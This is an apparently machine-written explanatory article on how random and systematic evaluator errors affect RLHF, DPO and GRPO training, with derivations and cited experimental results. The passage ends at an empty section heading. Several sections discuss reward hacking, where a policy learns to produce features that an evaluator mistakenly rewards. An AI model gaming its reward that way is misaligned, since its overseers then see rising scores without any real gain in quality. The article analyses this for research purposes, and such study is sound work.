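# Does noisy oversight make models more conservative or only differently wrong?

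## What is noisy oversight, and what would it mean for it to make a model conservative?

Noisy oversight is the supervision of an AI model by evaluators that are sometimes wrong. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, first train a model to predict large amounts of text and then adjust it using judgements of its answers. These judgements come from paid annotators, other AI models, and programs that compare an answer with a key or run code against tests. All of them make mistakes. A tired annotator may pick the worse of two answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic checking, gives the example of a program that compares strings and rejects "0.5" because the key has "1/2".

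Training passes these mistakes on to the model, but this may not always do harm. Random mistakes favour no particular kind of answer, so they might only weaken the effect of training and leave the model closer to where it started. If the model was acceptable at the start, the weaker training could act as a safety buffer. To assess this idea, we need to look at how an overseer's judgements change a model.

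### From judgements to training

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), involves two versions of the same model. The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. It starts as a copy of the reference model, which is the model as it was before RLHF.

In the usual set-up the reference model writes two responses to a prompt, A and B, and an evaluator picks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score r. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons:

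P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. A margin of 0 means a 50% chance that the evaluator prefers A, a margin of 1 means 73%, and a margin of 2 means 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so only margins affect the fit.

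The formula already allows for some disagreement. At a margin of 1, a faithful evaluator will still choose B about a quarter of the time, because the two responses are close in quality. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) separates this disagreement from labeling error by splitting annotation into two stages. The evaluator first forms a preference according to Bradley-Terry, and then something such as distraction may reverse the recorded label. The probability of a reversal is the flip rate, ε.

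Once the reward model is ready, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. To compute it, one samples responses from the policy, divides each response's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. It is zero when the two distributions match. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for this penalty: the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was fitted on, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

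This objective has an exact solution. For a prompt x and response y, the best policy is

policy(y | x) = reference(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. In other words, training reweights the reference model, multiplying the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, describe the two extremes. As β approaches zero, all probability moves to the highest-scoring response, and as β grows without limit the policy goes back to being the reference model.

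For any two responses A and B, Z(x) cancels, and the odds of A against B change by a factor of exp(margin / β). With β = 0.5, a margin of 1 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, while a margin of 0.5 multiplies them by about 2.7. So anything that reduces the learned margins keeps the policy closer to the reference model, even if β stays the same. Random flips reduce the margins by pulling the recorded preferences towards fifty-fifty. This effect, called shrinkage, is the basis of the hopeful argument.

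Another training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. This works because solving the equation above for the reward gives β times the log-ratio of policy to reference, plus a term that cancels in every margin. Pass-or-fail reinforcement learning, also known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model with a verifier that gives each response a 1 or a 0. It then makes responses that score above the average of their group more probable.

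The pass-or-fail method is often used without a KL penalty. Lambert notes in *Course on RLHF and post-training* that developers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, often dropped it. Without the penalty, the closed form gives no reason to expect the policy to settle near the reference model. A policy trained with a noisy verifier may still be close to the reference model at the end of a fixed training run, but only because it learned slowly, and a longer run could move it further away.

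### Four kinds of error

A driving test illustrates how evaluators' errors differ. The candidate's driving stands for the model's response, and the test should pass good drivers and fail bad ones.

Suppose a driving examiner judges perfectly, but a clerk swaps pass and fail on one result in ten, regardless of who drove or how well. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, calls this random classification noise. Every label flips independently with the same probability, which must stay below one half if the labels are to carry any information. The flip rate ε in preference data applies the same idea to comparisons.

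Now suppose the clerk is careful and the examiner is strict, failing 20% of good drivers and passing 5% of bad ones. A good driver who fails is a false negative, and a bad driver who passes is a false positive. The error is class-conditional, meaning that its rate depends only on the correct verdict, so all good drivers run the same risk of failing, whatever their style. According to Diochnos, theorists usually require only that the two rates add up to less than one, so either rate alone may be very high. If an examiner fails 60% of good drivers and passes 10% of bad ones, good drivers still pass four times as often as bad ones.

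A driving examiner with weak eyesight will make more mistakes in heavy rain. This kind of error is called instance-dependent because its rate varies with the particular case. Rain makes both wrongful passes and wrongful failures more common, but it doesn't favor any way of driving. Xu and colleagues model errors in preference labels similarly. They let the flip rate vary with the length of the two responses and with how hard the text is to read, reasoning that long or difficult answers tire annotators. They measure length by the average of the two lengths and the size of the gap between them, so a flip is equally likely whether the better response is the longer or the shorter one.

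Finally, an examiner might take a conspicuous turn of the head as proof of good observation and pass everyone who does it. This is a systematic error, or bias, because it depends on a property of the performance and always pushes the verdict the same way. Driving instructors would soon notice and teach their students to turn their heads conspicuously.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) makes the distinction that matters most for training, between random and systematic errors. An error is random if, once the correct verdict is fixed, it is independent of both the prompt and the response, and systematic if it depends on them. The careless clerk and the strict examiner both make random errors, and their error rates stay constant however the candidates change. The head-turning examiner makes systematic errors, and will pass more bad drivers as more candidates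 learn the trick, even without becoming any worse at the job.

The rain error is systematic by this definition because it depends on the conditions of the test, but candidates cannot make it rain. Gupta and Joshi therefore add a narrower category, which includes the head-turn but not the rain. They call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

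Statisticians often sort label errors into "completely at random", "at random" and "not at random", but Diochnos points out that there is no agreed version of this scheme. An earlier survey by Frénay and Verleysen puts errors that vary with the features of a case under "not at random", while Diochnos puts them under "at random" and keeps "not at random" for deliberate corruption. A result about "random noise" may therefore concern errors that vary with a case's features or errors that don't, depending on who wrote it.

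### Three meanings of "conservative"

The word "conservative" is no tidier, and much of the appeal of the safety-buffer idea comes from letting it slide between meanings.

"Conservative" can mean that the policy's distribution over responses stays close to the reference model's. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Risk in the Dual Domain* (2020) measures caution this way, using KL divergence from a baseline, in a passage headed "Caution as Proximity to a Prior". That was reasonable in its setting, because the baseline came from earlier training with a heavy penalty for entering a bad region. The term also appears in the name of a training loss, conservative DPO, which assumes that a share ε of the labels is wrong. According to Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, this loss gives each comparison less weight than ordinary DPO does, and it stops pushing the model towards the recorded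 winner once the model gives that preference a probability of 1 − ε.

"Conservative" can also mean that the policy exploits flaws in the reward less. Exploiting them is called reward hacking, and it raises the measured score without any real gain in quality. A direct remedy is pessimism, which lowers the reward wherever the reward model is uncertain. In Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, the uncertain reward has a mean μ and a variance σ², and if it follows a bell curve, the pessimistic reward is μ − σ²/(2β). When β is 0.5, a response with a mean score of 1.0 and a variance of 0.4 would count as 0.6. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for pessimism and the KL penalty for simplicity, but they stress that the two have distinct roles and need not be equal. If developers measure uncertainty by the disagreement among several reward models,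 pessimism can't correct a bias that all the models share, because that bias produces no disagreement.

In ordinary speech, a conservative assistant behaves cautiously. It refuses dangerous requests, hedges when the evidence is thin, or asks before doing something it cannot undo. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a KL penalty for departing from a base policy with an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain what a trusted person would do. We cannot tell from a model's KL divergence from its base policy whether it asks for help.

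Closeness guarantees neither of the other two. A policy can stay close to the reference model on average and still exploit flaws, because a large change in the frequency of a rare response may barely affect the average distance. Suppose the reference model gives some bad but overrated response once in 10,000 attempts, and the policy gives it once in 100, with the relative odds of all other responses unchanged. The bad response is now a hundred times more common, but the KL divergence is only about 0.036. With β = 0.1, the penalty is less than 0.004 reward points.

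Cautious behaviour is even easier to distinguish from closeness to the reference model. A policy identical to its reference model has a divergence of zero, and if the reference model answers dangerous questions, so does the policy. Training the policy to refuse them would increase the divergence, perhaps by a lot.

The meanings overlap in practice, which is why people confuse them. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) describe the main purpose of the KL penalty as limiting the damage from errors in the reward model, and *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) associates smaller penalties with more reward hacking. But this is a tendency that depends on which errors the reward contains.

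### Differently wrong

A model that is differently wrong, rather than conservative, moves as strongly as a well-supervised model would, but towards what the evaluator mistakenly rewards. The closed form shows why errors in the reward need not slow it down. Suppose the reward model adds a bonus of b to the score an error-free evaluator would give every response with some irrelevant feature, such as extra length. The optimal policy then multiplies the odds of responses with that feature by an extra factor of exp(b / β). With b = 1 and β = 0.5, the factor is 7.4, the same as for a genuine improvement worth one point. Nothing in the objective distinguishes the two, including the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved but not whether the change was good.

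If most of an evaluator's errors are random, the policy should therefore learn less and stay closer to the reference model, whereas if most are systematic, it should learn the wrong thing thoroughly. Real evaluators are likely to make both kinds of error at once, and the random errors might weaken the bias or only make it harder to see. Does noisy oversight hold models back in practice, and if it does, are those models safer or only wrong in a different direction?

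## Why do random labelling errors shrink what a model learns from preferences?

Suppose a faithful evaluator would prefer response A to response B with probability p, and distraction then reverses the recorded label with probability ε. A becomes the recorded winner either when the evaluator prefers A and the label survives, or when the evaluator prefers B and the label flips. Adding the two probabilities gives

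recorded preference for A = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

If each label is flipped with probability ε, preferences move towards 50%, with their distance from it multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.2, a 90% preference becomes 74%, while a 50% preference doesn't change. The preferred option remains the same as long as ε is below one half.

A reward model fitted to enough of these labels will reproduce the recorded preferences rather than the faithful ones, and so will a policy trained with DPO. The margin it learns is the logit of the recorded preference, log(q / (1 − q)), which is the inverse of the sigmoid. For a true margin m this works out as

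fitted margin = log( ((1 − ε)e^m + ε) / (εe^m + 1 − ε) )

The fitted margin has the same sign as m but is always smaller in size:

| True margin | Fitted at ε = 0.1 | Fitted at ε = 0.2 | Fitted at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 1.36 | 0.40 |
| No limit | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

For small margins, the formula is close to (1 − 2ε)m, so a flip rate of 0.2 leaves about 60% of the margin. Large margins shrink far more because the fitted margin cannot exceed log((1 − ε)/ε). When ε = 0.2, a response that is always better still loses 20% of its recorded comparisons, so it looks only moderately better from the labels alone.

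Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The reference model gives each of them half the time, the better one has a true margin of 2, and β is 0.5. With clean labels, training multiplies the odds of the better response by exp(2/0.5), or about 55, so the policy gives it 98% of the time. At ε = 0.2, the fitted margin is 0.99 and the policy gives the better response 88% of the time. At ε = 0.4, the margin is 0.31 and the share is 65%. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model is 0.60 with clean labels, 0.32 at ε = 0.2 and 0.05 at ε = 0.4, so noisier labels keep the policy closer to the reference model.

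Only the ratio margin/β matters, so halving the margin has the same effect as doubling β. For small margins, random flips have the same effect as raising β to β/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.2, this would raise β from 0.5 to 0.83. For the margin of 2 in the example, the equivalent β is about 1.

Even when label noise preserves the sign of the margin, the trained policy can still give the worse response more often than the better one. If the reference model gives the better response 10% of the time, training on clean labels raises that to 86%, but training on labels with ε = 0.2 raises it to only 44%, and with ε = 0.4 to only 17%.

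### When labels agree too well

Clean labels also cause a problem, because the KL penalty gets weaker as preferences approach certainty. If every evaluator prefers response A to response B, then p is 1, and the sigmoid reaches 1 only when the margin is infinite. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that an infinite margin divided by any β is still infinite, so the optimal policy never gives response B, however large β is.

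When a pair has only a few labels, they often all agree even though evaluators in general would not. If each evaluator has a 0.8 probability of choosing A, three evaluators will all choose A about half the time, and a model fitted to those three labels alone would predict that A always wins. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, note that a prompt usually appears only once or a few times in a preference dataset. With a single label per pair, the observed preference is always 0% or 100%.

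Random flips can restore a limit on how far training shifts the model. At a flip rate of ε, the fitted margin cannot exceed log((1 − ε)/ε), so training can multiply the odds of a response by at most ((1 − ε)/ε)^(1/β). When ε is 0.1, that maximum is 81 for β = 0.5 and 9 for β = 1, so the choice of β matters again. Here some noise acts as a regulariser, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely.

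Random labelling errors shrink the learned preferences only if the model pools evidence from many similar comparisons. If it memorises each pair separately, a flipped label produces an unbounded margin in favour of the wrong response.

Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF suffers less than DPO from unbounded margins because its reward models are underfitted. Regularising the reward model keeps its scores finite, so the KL penalty still constrains the policy. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this protection. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) brings the reward model back by training the policy to match its scores, but acknowledges that a reliable reward model must still come from preference data that may be noisy.

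The remedy that Azar and colleagues propose is called identity preference optimisation (IPO). Let d be the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied the odds of the recorded winner against the recorded loser. DPO minimises −log σ(βd), which keeps falling as d grows. IPO minimises

(d − 1/(2β))²

which is lowest at a finite value. If A wins a share p of the comparisons with B, the best value of d in A's favour is (2p − 1)/(2β). Even unanimous preferences push it no further than 1/(2β), so with β = 0.5 the odds change by a factor of at most 2.7.

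Random flips turn 2p − 1 into (1 − 2ε)(2p − 1), so they shrink every IPO target by the same proportion. This is exactly equivalent to increasing β in IPO, but only approximately so in DPO. In a summarisation experiment, *Design considerations in offline preference-based RL* found that IPO's squared loss outperformed DPO's logistic loss, and attributed the difference to the curvature of the losses. The logistic loss flattens out at large margins, while the squared loss is equally curved everywhere.

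### Adding shrinkage and removing it

Some methods shrink margins on purpose, and others try to undo the shrinkage that noise causes. Both kinds can start from DPO. Let q = σ(βd) be the model's current probability that the recorded winner is better. A DPO update raises the log-probability of the recorded winner and lowers that of the loser, and the gradient weight sets the size of the update. The table shows how this weight differs between methods, with the two right-hand columns calculated for ε = 0.2.

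| Method | Loss on one comparison | Gradient weight | Average first push, relative to DPO on clean labels | Fitted margin when the true margin is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log q | 1 − q | 60% | 0.99 |
| Conservative DPO | −(1 − ε) log q − ε log(1 − q) | 1 − q − ε | 36% | 0.56 |
| Robust DPO | [−(1 − ε) log q + ε log(1 − q)] / (1 − 2ε) | 1 − q + ε/(1 − 2ε) | 100% | 2.00 |

The first-push column matters because developers rarely train until the loss stops falling. At the start of training, q is one half for every pair, so a flipped label pushes the policy towards the worse response as strongly as a correct label pushes it towards the better one. Labelling errors therefore multiply the average push towards the better response by 1 − 2ε, even before any margin nears its limit.

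Conservative DPO comes from a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO. It uses label smoothing, which replaces a label of 100% with 1 − ε. Once q, the probability the model gives to the labelled preference, passes 1 − ε, the gradient weight turns negative and training lowers q back toward 1 − ε.

Conservative DPO shrinks the learned preference further, although people often describe it as a correction for noise. Huang and colleagues show that smoothing by an amount α moves the fitted preference from p to p + α − 2pα, which is the flip formula with α in place of ε. Smoothing labels that already contain flips therefore shrinks the preference twice. In the running example with ε = 0.2, the policy gives the better response 88% of the time under plain DPO and about 75% under conservative DPO. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues derive the conservative loss as an upper bound on the exact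 loss for flipped labels. Minimising this bound does not recover the clean margin, whereas minimising the exact loss would with enough data.

There is still a case for smoothing when data are scarce. Huang and colleagues treat it as a trade-off between bias and variance. Without smoothing, the gradient from a single label is right on average but varies a lot from label to label. With α = 0.5 it doesn't vary at all and carries no information. The α that minimises the expected squared error is 2p(1 − p), which is zero when the preference is certain and 0.21 when it is 88%. This holds even if no label has flipped, because ordinary disagreement between evaluators already makes single labels unreliable. Their method estimates the smoothing from how often the model's predictions match the labels, and in theory the model's prediction settles at 79% when the true preference is 88%. They call this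 equilibrium "conservative" because its predictions stay closer to 50%.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) illustrates a drawback of smoothing with a simulation that has 100 possible actions and 500,000 training samples clustered around two of them. Conservative DPO fitted the preference data accurately, but its policy still peaked in a low-reward region where the training data were concentrated. Plain DPO moved probability into the high-reward region. The paper also criticizes how conservative DPO treats near-ties. When the label p is 50%, the loss pulls the policy's odds back to those of the reference model, even though a tie gives no reason to change the policy. The paper instead multiplies the margin inside the loss by 2p − 1, so that a tie produces no update.

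Robust DPO, which Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proposed, removes the shrinkage by subtracting a little of the loss for the reversed label. If L is the ordinary DPO loss with the correct label and L′ is the loss with the label reversed, a correct label contributes ((1 − ε)L − εL′)/(1 − 2ε) and a flipped one contributes ((1 − ε)L′ − εL)/(1 − 2ε). These occur with probabilities 1 − ε and ε, so the L′ terms cancel in the average, leaving L multiplied by ((1 − ε)² − ε²)/(1 − 2ε). That factor equals 1, so the loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss on clean labels.

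Robust DPO takes larger steps than DPO on every label, including the flipped ones, and relies on the correct labels being in the majority. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, it needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO on clean labels to reach the same quality. That is about 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4.

Its gradient weight also never falls to zero, so the method removes the limit on the margin's growth along with the shrinkage. Overestimating the flip rate makes this worse. In the running example with ε = 0.2, the recorded preference for the better response is 73%. A developer who assumes ε = 0.3 will calculate the clean preference as (0.73 − 0.3)/0.4, which is 107%. No margin can produce a preference above 100%, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows without limit. Any estimate of the flip rate above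 about 27% has this effect.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested these losses by training GPT-2 Large, an early language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They trained on 10,000 comparisons and flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, DPO on clean labels averaged a reward of 0.99. On the flipped labels, plain DPO averaged 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83, IPO 0.82 and robust DPO 0.99. One would expect this order if shrinkage were the main problem.

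Training a separate reward model first changed the result. Plain training on flipped labels then gave 0.78, smoothing gave 0.87 and the unbiased loss gave 0.94. Shrinkage alone doesn't predict that smoothing would help here. Smoothing may have helped by keeping the reward model from fitting the flipped labels too closely.

A larger test points to the same limits. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 20,000 comparisons. They then measured how often a reward model preferred the trained model's answers to those of a model trained by DPO on clean labels. A score of 50% means the two models did equally well.

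| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |

Luo and colleagues gave both modified methods the true flip rate. Conservative DPO still did worse than plain DPO at every flip rate, which is consistent with double shrinkage. Robust DPO recovered only part of the lost performance, so something besides average shrinkage, most likely the extra variance, also hurt the model. We can't determine from win rates alone how much of the damage came from learning too little and how much from learning the wrong things.

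Newer methods try to work out which labels are wrong instead of assuming one flip rate for all. *PLC-DPO* (2026) treats each pair as possibly clean, flipped or tied, and weights the loss accordingly. In tests by Luo and colleagues, PLC-DPO and their own method both scored about 54% at all three flip rates, beating DPO trained on clean labels. But PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance, and it scored 53.8% even when no labels had been flipped. At least some of its advantage must therefore come from better regularisation rather than from detecting wrong labels.

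### What the prediction assumes

The derivation assumes that every pair has the same flip rate. If the rate varies, some margins shrink more than others, and the model can learn the wrong priorities as well as weak ones.

It also treats each pair in isolation, although a reward model has to give every response a single score. Suppose ε is 0.2, and evaluators compare A with C, B with D, and D with C, but never A with B. A's true margin over C is 5. B's margin over D and D's margin over C are both 2, so B is ahead of C by 4 and A is better than B by 1. After flips, the fitted margin between A and C is 1.36, while the two smaller margins become 0.99 each and add up to 1.97. Every compared pair keeps the right order, but the reward model now ranks B above A because large margins shrink more than small ones. This cannot happen if evaluators compare all pairs equally often, because flips then pull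 every response's average win rate towards 50% by the same proportion.

Luo and colleagues reach a related conclusion for a reward that is a weighted sum of features. The direction of the weights sets the relative importance of the features, and their scale sets how strong the preferences are. If flips are independent of the features and the features are spread symmetrically, the best-fitting weights keep their direction and only shrink in scale. In their simulations with random flips, robust DPO cut DPO's overall estimation error from 0.63 to 0.41 but left the error in direction unchanged at 0.38, so it corrected only the scale. With the correct labels, the error in direction was only 0.15, so the flips harmed the direction too, even though they favoured no feature. A limited sample contains chance patterns of flips, and knowing the flip rate doesn't help to remove them.

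Chance patterns matter less with more data. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) studies training that stops after a limited number of steps, as most real training does. Its theorem covers DPO, IPO and similar losses, and assumes that the model's internal representations of the examples form two clusters with opposite preferences. If the clusters are well separated, the model ranks nearly all new pairs correctly as long as the flip rate ε stays below a threshold just short of one half. With N comparisons, the gap between that threshold and one half narrows roughly as √(log N / N). If the clusters overlap, the model needs many more comparisons to reach the same accuracy. In both cases, the expected accuracy is 50% when ε is one half. Because accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, it can stay near 100% while the margins shrink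 a great deal.

Im and Li also analyse noise from evaluators who are vague rather than careless. They model this by dividing the true margin by a constant ω before the evaluator chooses. This shrinks every margin in the same proportion and sets no ceiling, so vague evaluators resemble a larger β more closely than careless ones do.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) offers some evidence that large datasets average out noise. Its experiment used 300,000 comparisons with labels drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels. The results followed the same scaling trend as with noiseless labels, though slightly less closely. The paper's theory predicts this trend for noisy labels only when there are more comparisons. The noise was ordinary disagreement rather than flips, and disagreement is concentrated on close pairs,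 where a wrong label does the least harm.

The most important assumption for a safety buffer is that β stays fixed, because developers choose β. In the running example, lowering β from 0.5 to about 0.25 returns the policy to 98% despite a flip rate of 0.2. Developers who try several values of β and keep the one with the best results on a test set may well do this without knowing that the labels are noisy. Training code that rescales rewards to a standard spread may well have the same effect.

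Retuning β cannot restore all margins at once, because large margins have shrunk proportionally more than small ones. If β is set so that a margin of 2 counts as 2 again, a margin of 0.5 counts as 0.6 and a margin of 5 as only 2.8. The policy then reacts too strongly to small differences in quality and too weakly to large ones. Halving β also doubles the effect of every sampling error in the fitted margins, so the policy moves as far as it would have with clean labels but follows a less accurate reward.

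## What do random errors do when the reward is a pass or a fail?

Random false positives and false negatives from a verifier weaken the training signal much as flipped preference labels do. Whether the weaker signal keeps the policy close to the reference model depends on the training algorithm.

### How GRPO learns from passes and fails

A popular algorithm for this kind of training is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It repeats four steps:

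1. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, for example eight.
2. The verifier gives each response a 1 or a 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The outcome is the response's advantage.
4. An update makes responses with positive advantages more probable and responses with negative advantages less probable.

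If two of the eight responses pass, each pass has an advantage of 1.73 and each fail has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

Suppose a verifier passes 90% of right responses and 20% of wrong ones. The difference between the two rates, 0.7, is called Youden's index, or J. J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that passes right and wrong responses equally often, and negative for one that passes wrong responses more often. If a verifier reverses each verdict with probability ε, then J = 1 − 2ε, the same factor by which random flips shrink preferences.

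Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how J affects GRPO. Let p be the probability that the policy gives a wrong response to some prompt. On average, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. J/σ is the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong responses. One factor of p(1 − p) appears because the algorithm needs both right and wrong responses to compare. The other appears because probabilities near 0 or 1 barely respond to small changes in the model.

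Only J can change the sign of this expression. If J is positive, p falls towards 0. Noise in the verifier then changes how fast p falls but not where it ends up, which the paper calls "rate, not fate". If J is 0, training doesn't move p on average. If J is negative, p rises towards 1 and training makes the policy worse.

Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. The slowdown grows as the policy improves, though. If a verifier reverses 20% of its verdicts, J is 0.6. According to the equation, reducing wrong responses from 50% to 10% then takes about 1.9 times as long as with a perfect verifier, and reducing them from 50% to 1% takes about 3.8 times as long. With a perfect verifier, σ shrinks as wrong responses become rare, and dividing by a small σ amplifies the remaining signal. False negatives keep σ large, so the noisy run doesn't get this amplification.

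The policy may also end up far from the reference model. Rad and colleagues predict that when J is positive, the policy will stop giving wrong responses and concentrate on whichever correct method was most probable at the start. A noisy verifier delays both changes but does not prevent them.

### Where a KL penalty stops the policy

A KL penalty changes this, because it pulls the policy back more strongly the further it moves. Rad and colleagues show that the pull and the push balance at exactly one stable point, p*, where

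β × [L(p*) − L(p_ref)] = −η × C × (J/σ) × p*(1 − p*)

Here p_ref is the reference model's probability of a wrong response, and L(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) is the log-odds. C is at most 2 and is larger when the policy relies on only a few methods. The left side is the effect of the penalty, and the right side is the opposing effect of the reward, with σ measured at p*.

When J is positive, the resting point lies between the reference model and perfect accuracy. When J is 0, it is the reference model itself. When J is negative, it is worse than the reference model. If the penalty is strong, the resting point is approximately

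p* ≈ p_ref − (ηCJ/β) × [p_ref(1 − p_ref)]² / σ(p_ref)

so the distance the policy moves is proportional to J and inversely proportional to β.

To see what this means in numbers, suppose the reference model is wrong half the time, false positives and false negatives are equally common, and ηC/β is 2. Solving the balance equation gives:

| J | Wrong responses at the resting point | Strong-penalty approximation | KL divergence from the reference model |
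|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 25% | 0.093 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 35% | 0.038 |
| 0.2 | 45% | 45% | 0.005 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| −0.2 | 55% | 55% | 0.005 |

A noisier verifier keeps the policy closer to the reference model, however long training runs. This is the safety buffer that the hopeful argument describes. But the policies at J = 0.2 and J = −0.2 are equally close to the reference model, even though the first is better than the reference model and the second is worse.

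The closed-form solution for KL-penalised training gives the same pattern. On average, a right response earns J more reward than a wrong one, so J acts as the margin, and the best policy multiplies the odds of a right response by exp(J/β). With β = 0.5, this factor is 7.4 for a perfect verifier, 3.3 at J = 0.6 and 0.67 at J = −0.2. GRPO settles at somewhat different points because it divides by σ.

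As with preference training, a developer can cancel the buffer by weakening the penalty. If ηC/β rises from 2 to 4 in the example, the policy trained at J = 0.6 settles at 27% wrong responses, slightly below the 29% reached with a perfect verifier and the stronger penalty. At J = −0.2, the same change raises wrong responses from 55% to 60%.

Random verifier errors therefore have a lasting conservative effect on a policy only when training includes a KL penalty. Without the penalty, only the training budget limits how far the policy moves.

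### Tests with random flips

Rad and colleagues tested the role of J by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems and flipped the verdicts of the unit tests at random. Each run lasted 1,410 steps with groups of eight responses and no KL penalty, and they repeated each setting five times. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems at the first attempt. After training, the results were:

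| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the theory at every value of J. The runs were too short to test whether noisy training eventually catches up, and Rad and colleagues take no position on whether it does. The table shows that with this limited training, the model at J = 0.3 made between a fifth and two fifths of the clean run's improvement. None of these runs included a KL penalty, so they don't test the theoretical result about where training settles under one.

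The two runs at J = 0.3 may differ because their σ differs. At the start, only about 13% of responses were right. With no false positives and 70% false negatives, very few responses earned a reward, and σ was about 0.19. With 70% false positives, σ was about 0.44. The push J/σ was about 2.3 times as strong in the run with false negatives. This crude calculation treats all problems as equally hard, but it ranks the two runs correctly.

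According to the equation, a verifier so close to chance should have made the model worse only slowly, but at J = −0.1 the model lost nearly all its ability. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing model wrote longer responses, which exceeded the length limit and automatically received a zero. Some of these would have been right if the model had finished them. If so, the random errors led to a systematic one, which pushed J down further.

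Larger models can tolerate heavy noise. Gupta and Joshi report that in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), Lv, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J equal to 0.2. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when trained with clean rewards. When the rewards were reversed for 50% of the questions, which makes J equal to 0, the model didn't learn.

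This model kept about 95% of the clean improvement at J = 0.2, while the coding model kept less than half at J = 0.3. Part of the difference may come from this model's very low starting score. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 41.6% for the same untrained model on the same test, so the set-up used by Lv and colleagues probably hid some of the model's existing ability, for instance through the prompt or the required answer format. Training may recover hidden ability quickly even from a weak signal.

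Lv and colleagues also found that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped. J was 0.4, so the theory predicts only slower learning. The noise may not be the only cause. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the same model on short Python problems with error-free rewards. Its average reward on held-out problems peaked at 0.658, then fell to 0.505 by the end of the run. If training this model is already unstable without noise, adding noise could easily make it collapse.

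### Flipping whole groups or single responses

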